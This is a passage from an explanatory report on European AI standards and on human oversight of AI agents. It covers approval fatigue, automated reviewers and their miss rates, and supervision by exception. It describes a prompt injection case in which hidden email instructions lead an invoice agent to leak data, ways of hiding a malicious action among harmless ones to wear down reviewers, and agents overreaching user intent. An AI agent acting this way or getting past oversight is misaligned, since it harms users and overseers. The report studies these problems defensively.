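Providers don't have to use the finished standards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. A provider can interpret the law for itself instead, but it then gets no presumption of conformity.

Suppose the recruitment vendor has built a system of alerts that it believes works better than the design in the standard. If an authority asks, the vendor has to show that its alerts satisfy Article 14, and it cannot be sure that authorities in other countries will agree. A competitor that follows the cited standard is presumed to comply. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) advertises this benefit as legal certainty and a clearer route to conformity. CEN and CENELEC want companies to use their standards, but a cautious lawyer would probably also advise the vendor to follow the standard.

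Certain European safety laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have followed harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, limits this option for products that contain high-risk AI. Manufacturers can assess these products themselves only if they also apply harmonised standards, or an official substitute, for all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight. A manufacturer that follows every standard except the one on oversight would therefore need an outside body to assess its product.

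The recruitment vendor does not face this cost, because the Act lets most providers in its category assess their own systems whichever method they use. In Arthur's model, the legal bonus *p* is larger for the manufacturer than for the vendor, so the manufacturer needs a much better alternative to justify leaving the standard.

The official substitute for the standards is a set of "common specifications" that the Commission can write itself. It told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Unless it writes them, a design outside the standards has no official way to gain the same legal advantage. This would not favour any one design if the standard allowed several, so the freedom the text leaves matters at least as much as its legal status.

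### The American approach

In the United States, a standard for agents would gain force mainly through buyers and supervisors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to a briefing by the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the initiative supports industry-led technical standards and open protocols for agents.

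NIST began by requesting comments, due by 9 March, on how to secure agents, including how people should supervise them and when an agent should escalate a problem. It planned listening sessions for April with the finance, health care and education sectors. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and how companies should limit agents' permissions, with comments due by 2 April.

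None of this is binding, but Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what companies demand from suppliers. It advises companies to take part before that happens. Pillsbury is a law firm with services to sell here, but the hospital group's purchasing rule reached the bakery by the same route.

If NIST's work entrenches anything, it will more likely be a system of identities and permissions than a particular job for the human overseer. A protocol that lets one company's agent prove its identity to another company's software becomes more useful with every company that adopts it, while an approval screen does not, so *s* in Arthur's formula is larger for the protocol. Identity and permission systems still affect oversight, because a company can only restrict or stop an agent that it can identify.

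### Five doublings

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks their progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

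If this continues, the growth over a period of *t* months is:

**growth = 2^(t/3.6)**

From the start of the logging enquiry on 28 May 2026 to the start of the recruitment vendor's duties on 2 December 2027 is 18 months. Dividing 18 by 3.6 gives five doublings, and 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. The same calculation works for other parts of the process:

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
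|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 amendment, from proposal to entry into force | 8.2 | 2.3 | About 5-fold |
| The logging draft, from enquiry to planned publication | 12 | 3.3 | About 10-fold |
| The logging draft, from enquiry to the start of duties | 18 | 5 | 32-fold |
| A five-year gap between reviews of a standard | 60 | 16.7 | About 100,000-fold |

The trend, traced back from 27 hours in November 2026, implies a horizon of about 9 hours when the enquiry opened. Thirty-two times that is roughly 285 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. The experts who commented on the draft could therefore try out agents that manage about a day's work, but the standard will apply to agents that may manage about seven weeks of it.

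The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If doubling slowed to once every six months, the same 18 months would bring an eightfold increase. The last row of the table shows why a five-year rule should not be based on the length of task that agents can handle today, but it is not a sensible forecast, since it implies tasks that would take a person more than a thousand years.

### What a time horizon leaves out

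How hard an agent is to oversee depends more on what a company asks it to do than on what its model can finish, which is what the time horizon measures. A 32-fold longer time horizon therefore does not make an agent 32 times harder to oversee. The invoice agent's monthly job has twelve steps, and it will still have about twelve in December 2027, even if the model behind it could by then work for weeks.

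Oversight may even become easier for jobs of a fixed length. A model that succeeds half the time on a 285-hour task will probably make fewer mistakes on a one-hour task than today's models do, so the accountant might find one false debt a year instead of one a month. But the accountant may then stop checking because errors are so rare.

The harm an agent can do also has little to do with how long it works. Deleting the only copy of a patient's records takes a second. A proof may take a mathematician weeks, but a computer can check it quickly, and a wrong proof harms nobody if the check rejects it. METR's harder new tasks have checkable answers, which makes them useful for measurement but unlike many office jobs, such as the recruitment agent's, where there is no answer key for which applicant should rank first.

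Still, companies will probably give agents longer jobs as time horizons grow, since they buy agents to save labour. If the number of actions grew in proportion to the length of the job, a twelve-step job would become one of 384 steps. At a minute per approval, a person would need more than six hours to approve them all. Proportional growth is only a guess, because a more capable agent might write one program that does the work of a hundred separate tool calls. A person would then have fewer actions to approve, but each would be much harder to understand.

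A standard drafted in 2026 may assume that a person can follow an agent's work from beginning to end. That assumption could fail before the standard applies, and METR's time-horizon trend gives a rough idea of how soon to check it again.

### A delay with six days to spare

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. European Parliament Research still listed both dates in late October.

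Legislators' reasons included the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. This is strong evidence that standard-setting is slow. More than three years after the Commission's original request, companies had one cited standard, and it covered neither logging nor human oversight.

The same episode is evidence that European legislators can change course, even on a statute already in force. They saw that the timetable had failed and replaced it within about eight months, which is fast for a law that needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The change came less than two years after the law entered into force.

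But legislators changed the date, the easiest part to change, and left Articles 12 and 14 as they were. Companies welcome extra time, and a new date doesn't require anybody to rebuild a product. Redefining human oversight in the law would divide companies, unions and governments much more sharply, so a substantive change would probably take about eight months at best.

The amendment did create one way to limit some of the AI Act's requirements, including those on logging and oversight, without a new statute each time. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws already protect people equally well, and it can limit the requirements there. This applies only to AI in certain regulated products and does not help the recruitment vendor.

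Waiting also has a drawback, because the recruitment agent can rank applicants for sixteen more months without the Act's oversight duties. The delay will have left those applicants unprotected for no good reason if the logging standard turns out to be roughly right, but if the standard is badly wrong, its drafters will have had time to find out before companies paid to follow it.

A less visible part of the amendment may do more to preserve old designs. If a company has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new dates, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant design change triggers the full set of duties. Suppose the recruitment vendor launches in 2027 with per-action approval, and in 2028 wants to replace it with a better system of alerts. If an authority would count that as a significant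 change, the vendor could lose its exemption by making the improvement, and keeping the old approvals would be cheaper.

How often this happens will depend on how authorities interpret "significant". Agent vendors tend to replace their underlying models frequently, and a big enough replacement could end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design has changed.

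### Can a first standard be undone?

Early standards could shape later ones even after their faults are known, and the 2026 amendment makes this likely in one respect. It tells the Commission to request further standards for products that fall under both the AI Act and another safety law, and legislators wrote that the new standards should build on those already cited. Makers of machinery may also rely on the AI Act's standards until their own sector has some. A weak definition of human oversight in the first standard could therefore spread to lifts, toys and factory robots.

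The standards also refer to one another. To apply the logging draft, a company needs the standards on quality management and risk management, as well as the international one on logging. The draft lists all three with a dash in place of the year. If the final text fills in those years, companies will have to use those editions even after newer ones come out. Revising one standard could then mean updating several others.

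In one case, however, being first and international did not protect a standard from replacement. ISO published a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023, and JTC 21 would have saved a lot of time by adopting it. But the Commission compared it with the Act, decided that it used a different idea of risk, and ruled it unsuitable. The committee then wrote EN 18286.

CEN and ISO also review their standards at least every five years, and their members decide whether to keep, revise or withdraw them. A committee can start earlier, as JTC 21 has promised to do for the drafts that skip the formal vote. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can also object that a standard does not fully meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

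These procedures allow a bad standard to be reversed, but not quickly. The quality management standard, the fastest of the group, took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If a revised logging standard moved at the same speed, its assumptions would be about a year old when it gained legal effect. At METR's rate, time horizons would have grown tenfold in that year.

A standard's content can fall behind even sooner. Nannini and colleagues report that security researchers catalogued attacks on agents, and defences against them, only after the drafting cycle for the cybersecurity standard, and the January 2026 drafts did not include their findings. They also quote The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". This prediction concerned unfinished texts, which the committee has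 had time to improve since.

The citation system disadvantages vendors that adopt a revised standard early. The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard in the Official Journal, and a new edition carries the presumption of conformity only after the Commission has assessed and cited it. Suppose JTC 21 publishes a much better edition of its logging standard in 2029. Until the Commission cites it, a vendor that switches to the new edition has a weaker legal position than a competitor that stays with the old one.

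## Approval before each action

Per-action approval is the most obvious way to keep a person in charge of an agent. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 agent systems in real use ask a person to accept or reject individual actions during the work. A committee writing a standard on human oversight could easily settle on this design, because it is already common and simple to inspect. But reviewers often stop reading the requests, and many requests leave out the facts that would show something is wrong. Adding those facts can make reviewers even less likely to read the requests, because longer requests take more time.

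### How it works and why it came first

An agent works in a loop. Its language model proposes a tool call, ordinary software runs the call, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next one. Per-action approval pauses the loop after each proposal until a person approves or refuses the call. A refused call never runs, and the agent has to find another way or stop.

Products differ in how often they ask for approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code's old default was to ask before every file write and shell command, but not before reading or searching files. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found that ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action its permission settings covered. They found no way to approve anything in advance.

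There were good reasons to start with this design. A user can't list in advance everything an agent may need to do, because new sub-tasks come up during the work. The user also knows things that the instructions leave out, such as which folder holds the only copy of something. If a second model checks the agent instead, text that fools the agent may also fool the checker. Wang and colleagues conclude from similar arguments that people have to stay involved in security decisions. The pause is also easy to build because the common software kits for agents include it, as Turan (2026) notes in *Oversight Has a Capacity*.

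Requiring approval before each action constantly interrupts the user. Wang and colleagues estimate that one request to a programming agent, such as reorganising the code that handles logins, can set off dozens of approval prompts. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of using an agent to save time.

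### A dangerous command and 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic published the most direct test so far of whether people catch a dangerous request. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

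Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, and the other 910 approved it. With this many testers, chance would shift that percentage by only about two points either way.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many requests, most of them harmless.

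But fatigue explains less of the result than one might expect. Testers still approved about 83% of the commands early in a session, before they had much time to get tired. They may have brought the habit of approving from their own work, not understood the command, or not cared what happened to a practice project. Anthropic's figures can't separate these explanations, which call for different remedies. For example, shorter sessions might help a tired reviewer, but not one who can't read shell commands.

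In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests (an earlier figure from Anthropic was 93%). A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of requests were harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that anyone has stopped reading. But testers late in a session refused a clearly dangerous command only about 5% of the time, hardly more often than users refuse requests in general. The comparison is rough because the people and settings differed, but it suggests that by then the testers were barely distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones.

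Users treat plans very differently from permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come less often than permission requests, are written in plain language, and concern something the user has an opinion about. The figure shows that users read plans, but not that they are good at spotting danger in them, since many of the rejections probably mean that the user wanted the job done another way. An agent may also depart from a plan after a person has approved it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers nevertheless treated the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do.

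Much of a product's use can go on without per-action approval even when approval is the default. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned off its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

The study has important limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the result to justify its new default, the automated reviewer, which blocked most of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also didn't report whether it randomized how late in the session each tester saw the command. If it didn't, the people who had answered 50 prompts by then may have been faster and less careful from the start.

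The software developer Simon Willison, who had predicted a major security disaster involving coding agents in 2026, found the result on human reviewers easy to believe. He was more doubtful about Anthropic's claims that its new system resists attacks and wanted independent confirmation.

### What other studies found

Independent evidence mostly points the same way, but it doesn't suggest that people always miss six dangerous actions out of seven.

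In code review, a person reads a finished change before it enters a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But the agents also improved during that time, which could justify more approvals. The study had no direct measure of code quality, so it can't show how much of the change was habit.

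Even developers who are generally careful seem to approve some agent actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action this way. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write, 61% said the same. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70% against 43%). This may be partly because heavy users hear about more incidents and also answer more requests, but the gap remained after adjusting for how much people used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

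Only 47.7% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they read permission requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and respondents probably overstated how careful they are.

People did much better in one experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 34 people from outside the software industry to approve or deny each of 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants approved 96 of the 238 such requests (40.3%) and refused the rest. Nearly all let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 of the 34 let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

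Those requests were in everyday language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were overreach. A developer in the middle of a long session has none of these advantages. Most of Yan's cases were also matters of judgment, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, so the two refusal rates don't measure the same skill. Still, the difference suggests that approval works much better when people get only a few requests and can understand them.

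Yan also let another 35 people set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose to allow it, forbid it or be asked each time, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Yet they felt highly in control, as did the people who were asked to approve each action. This matters for lock-in because users who feel in control have little reason to demand a better design, even when switching would be very easy.

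### When more requests mean less safety

If attention runs out, asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. Turan works this out with a simple model. A reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first *C* requests, where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. After that, each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, until it reaches a floor of 20%. For a reviewer who has already seen *n* requests, with *n* above *C*, the chance is:

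**r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C), but never less than 0.2**

With a capacity of 25, the chance is 60% after 45 requests and 20% from 65 onward.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, and actions 20, 60, 100, 140 and 180 are dangerous. One company has a reviewer check every action. The reviewer's chance of catching the dangerous ones is 1 for the first, 0.3 for the second and 0.2 for each of the last three, so the reviewer catches 1.9 of them on average. Another company sorts the actions by risk and has its reviewer check only 20. If those 20 include four of the dangerous actions, the reviewer catches all four.

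The second company's advantage depends on how well it chooses which actions need approval. If only one of the dangerous actions is among the 20, the reviewer catches only that one, and the company would have done better to require approval for every action.

Turan ran a larger version of this on 125 coding actions, chosen to be difficult, with a language model doing the sorting:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
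|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

No people took part in this simulation. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from assuming that reviewers tire, and that nobody has fitted the curve to real reviewers. Two-thirds of the actions in the test set were dangerous, far more than an office would normally see.

Results from Anthropic's testers give some support to the invented example's assumption that reviewers catch less as requests add up, but not to its starting catch rate, because real reviewers were far from perfect even when fresh. If the reviewer in the example instead catches 17% of dangerous commands up to the fiftieth request and 5% after that, the company that sorts well catches an average of about 0.7 of the five, and the company that asks about everything catches about 0.4. Asking less often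 still helps, but it is not enough by itself, because both companies miss nearly all the dangerous commands.

An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the system sent 26%, the attack needed about 100 harmless actions to have any chance of success. Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to try this, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

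### When nothing in the request looks wrong

A reviewer can also read every word of a request and still approve something harmful, because the evidence against it lies in earlier steps.

Suppose the company has told its invoice agent to send the auditor only summary totals. At step 9, while searching old emails, the agent opens a supplier's message with hidden instructions to copy the raw invoice rows into the report, and it follows them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. At step 12, the agent asks the accountant for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Approval seems sensible because the accountant knows the auditor, expects a report and sees an ordinary file name, but the file contains the raw invoice rows, which the company did not want sent.

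Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, use almost the same case to explain what they call a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the proposed action with earlier events, such as where a file's contents came from. A local violation is visible in the request itself, for example when the agent asks to send money to a forbidden recipient. Even a perfectly alert accountant would have to guess whether a request was part of a cumulative violation.

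Developers face a similar problem when a request shows a command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks to run a routine command to build a program. If one of the program's outside components is malicious, the build can secretly read the key that the developer's computer uses to log in to other machines. The request looks like hundreds of earlier ones, and its wording gives the developer no reason to refuse.

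Hossain and colleagues tested whether showing more evidence helps. They asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, or 960 in total, and half of the requests were unsafe. Each participant used one of four screens:

- A plain prompt gave a short description of the action.
- An exact prompt added details such as the file and the recipient.
- A full log also gave the user's original instructions and every earlier event in time order.
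- A linked-evidence screen held the same facts as the full log but joined the relevant ones in a single statement. In the invoice case, it told the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor.

The linked-evidence screen never told the reviewer whether the action broke the rules. The last column below multiplies the median decision time by 200 to estimate how long a person would need to review 200 actions:

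| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Time for 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 54 minutes |
| Exact prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1 hour 18 minutes |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 2 hours 9 minutes |
| Linked evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1 hour 51 minutes |

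Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Arranging those facts better, as linked evidence instead of a full log, was associated with a further drop in unsafe approvals, from 32.5% to 24.2%, but this difference is statistically uncertain. After adjustment, the estimated drop was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. Linked evidence may therefore be no safer than a full log, although people decided faster with it.

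Linked evidence didn't help participants catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. The numbers are small, but such cases would probably become more common as agents take on longer jobs.

Hossain and colleagues tested only 20 unpaid volunteers on each screen and didn't register their analysis in advance. Half the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers a strong reason to stay suspicious. In an office where one request in a thousand is unsafe, people would probably pay less attention.

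The statements on the linked-evidence screen were also correct, because the researchers had prepared them. A real product would need software that traces where each file came from. Hossain and colleagues built a version that caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations when it had a complete record of events, but only 51 when part of the record was missing. A reviewer who trusts the statements will probably approve most of the violations that the software misses.

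### The price of better evidence

Showing reviewers more information is not enough to fix per-action approval, as the time column shows. With a plain prompt, reviewing 200 actions takes nearly an hour, and reviewers approve more than half of the unsafe ones. Linked evidence doubles the time, and reviewers still approve about a quarter. These times are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the median decision time by 200. A few slow decisions can push the real total higher, while a bored reviewer will speed up and lower it.

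Better evidence also led people to refuse more harmless requests. At the rates in the study, a person who reviewed 200 harmless requests would refuse about 17 with the plain prompt and about 28 with linked evidence. Users who currently refuse 3% of requests would be unlikely to accept that many refusals.

More evidence doesn't always lead to better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues built a screen that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people, participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

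### Where approval still earns its place

Approval works best for a few decisions that would be hard to undo, when the reviewer has the evidence at hand. Those decisions warrant approval because some harm is permanent. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports where they could tell whether the user recovered the data, 40% involved irreparable loss or leakage.

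People also seem to consider such requests more carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely than other requests. Wu and colleagues found that developers who look at the changes in a file before accepting them are less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. Both findings rely on self-reports, but they fit the better results in Yan's experiment.

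Some companies already limit approval in this way. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. It requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and it refuses some high-risk tasks. Microsoft has told US officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Anthropic argues that its automated reviewer is safer for most users, but it still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

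The timing of a request also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes agents that run from start to finish and ask the user to confirm only the final result. For the invoice agent, a check at the end would be too late to stop the email. Salerno and colleagues report that the study's 48 participants preferred to confirm at points along the way.

A sensible arrangement for the invoice agent would have the accountant approve the email at step 12, and would show where the attachment's contents came from next to the company's instruction to send totals only. Reading this takes 33 seconds once a month, so the accountant has time to do it. For the ledger correction at step 10, the accountant needs to see the original invoice instead, because tracing the €18,400 back to the right file would not reveal the misreading.

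Someone still has to decide which actions need approval, and a fixed rule may suit one company but not another. The hospital group's rule requires a person to approve every outgoing email. At the bakery, that would mean checking one email a month, which the owner will probably read. If a hospital's agent sends 200 emails a day, checking them with linked evidence takes nearly two hours a day, and the reviewer will soon start clicking "approve" without looking.

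## Supervision by exception, automated reviewers and what the rules allow

Experienced users of agents often stop approving each action. Instead, they let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. In 2026, some products began to leave individual approvals to a second model. A law that required a person to approve every action would force these users back to a method they have largely given up. European law mostly doesn't require such approval, but it comes close for face recognition, and Spain's official guidance recommends something similar for all high-risk systems.

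### What people do with practice

In February 2026 Anthropic published data on how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary.

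The interruptions show that people were paying attention, but not that they were catching dangerous actions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason (32%) was to give Claude missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the five most common reasons don't include danger. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

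The median length of these turns was about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. The data is therefore weak evidence of how people would supervise an agent that works for days.

Businesses that build their own products on Claude show a similar pattern. People were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes counted a person as involved when nobody was.

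Agents can also ask for help. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but the subagent that read €1,840 as €18,400 might not have had any to report.

Nearly half of the tool calls in the business data came from software engineering, where people can test the result before they use it. Anthropic expects the move away from approvals to be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

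### A model that reviews the agent's actions

Claude Code's automated reviewer, which Anthropic calls auto mode, became available as a preview in March 2026. Anthropic describes a process with four main steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run immediately. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a separate model. It first gives a quick yes or no, and Anthropic has told it to block when in doubt.
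3. If the quick check objects, the model looks at the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If the model still objects, the action does not run, and the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer compares each action with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

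Anthropic measured how often the reviewer blocked harmless actions and how often it missed dangerous ones:

| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the more careful check makes the product much less annoying but lets more dangerous actions through, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the quick check alone would block 850, and both checks together block 40.

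The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

In the August test, the reviewer blocked 89% of the planted commands, while the human testers refused 13.6%. Willison points out that the reviewer would still have let 11% through. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, while the real cases from March often looked like reasonable attempts to solve a problem, so the fall in misses from 17% to 11% doesn't prove that the reviewer improved.

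Keeping a person as a second check would have added very little in that test, although a person with something to lose might add more. The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task, so the reviewer may not explain the whole difference.

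Trajectory Labs, an outside firm paid by Anthropic, tested prompt injection attacks. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against those models without auto mode's reviewer, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, made a bigger difference, cutting the attack success rate from about 19% to 6%. OpenAI had updated its reviewer by the time the results came out.

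A reviewer of this kind would not have caught the false debt. The company told its invoice agent to correct the ledger and email the auditor, so both actions matched the instructions. The reviewer doesn't receive the contents of the files the agent reads, so it could not have compared €18,400 with the original invoice. It is meant to stop actions that are destructive or go beyond what the user wanted, and somebody else still has to check the numbers.

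### From preview to default

Anthropic took about five months to move auto mode from a preview to the August default. In late October it announced that most other Claude apps would follow within a week. The change has been slower for large organisations. In August Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default within about a month, but on 22 October it was still promising to email their administrators before the change. This fits the idea that a company's procedures are harder to change than its software, although Anthropic may have had other reasons for the delay.

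Other companies combine people and software differently. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes several arrangements. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask the user for confirmation or hand over control so the user can change the details. LangChain, a software kit for building agents, lets a company choose which tool calls a person must approve, edit or reject. Microsoft offers AI approvals in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents.

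The market for these products doesn't seem to have locked in one design. Several support more than one kind of supervision, so a company can change its oversight without changing its supplier. In terms of Arthur's model, this keeps switching costs low.

Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves itself reliable. But a good record covers only the tasks the agent has already done. An agent that reconciles invoices correctly for a year has not shown that it can negotiate with suppliers.

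### When no alert goes off

Supervision by exception works only if something prompts the person to step in. Passi and Singh spent time in a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to measure how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those results, but it used one fly to represent the whole group.

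That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. An alert for unusual results would not have gone off, because the answer looked normal.

Passi and Singh argue that an overseer needs four things: knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the ability to intervene in time. In the products they observed, vendors mostly provided ways to intervene and sometimes to control the agent, but gave less attention to helping the overseer understand the system or see what it was doing. The overseer may then become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had no real chance of preventing.

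Passi and Singh recommend showing the overseer a few signs that matter for the task. Showing everything would not solve the problem, because nobody can read a long log while the agent keeps working. In the same laboratory, a researcher plotted the movement of a fly's left and right legs. The two lines should alternate when it walks, so the researcher could see at a glance whether the data made sense. For the invoice agent, a chart of each supplier's monthly bills would make a tenfold jump easy to spot.

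Not every error produces such signs. The researcher also described one that shifts every label by one video frame and leaves the chart looking normal. These examples come from test tasks in one laboratory, so they show how oversight can fail but not how often it does.

Mitchell and colleagues raise the longer-term problem that people get worse at a job they no longer do. The better an automated system becomes, the less practice they get. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. An accountant who has not reconciled an account in three years may not notice when an agent does it badly. An automated reviewer could make this worse by handling the ordinary cases and leaving the person with a few difficult ones.

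Evidence for this effect in people who supervise agents is still limited. Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into earlier kinds of automation and other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and on developers' accounts of their own experience. They anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while people have to authorise an agent's actions, which often happen faster than they can follow.

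Their remedies include having overseers regularly do the task without AI, rotating people between jobs, and planting known errors to see who catches them. With planted errors, a company could measure how often its overseers catch mistakes. If the accountant catches nine out of twelve in a year, the company knows far more than it would from counting clicks on "approve".

Samir Passi co-wrote both critiques, so they are not fully independent. Neither gives much reason to go back to having a person approve every action, because someone who clicks "approve" all day can also lose skill and take the blame for failures they couldn't see.

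### Article 14, clause by clause

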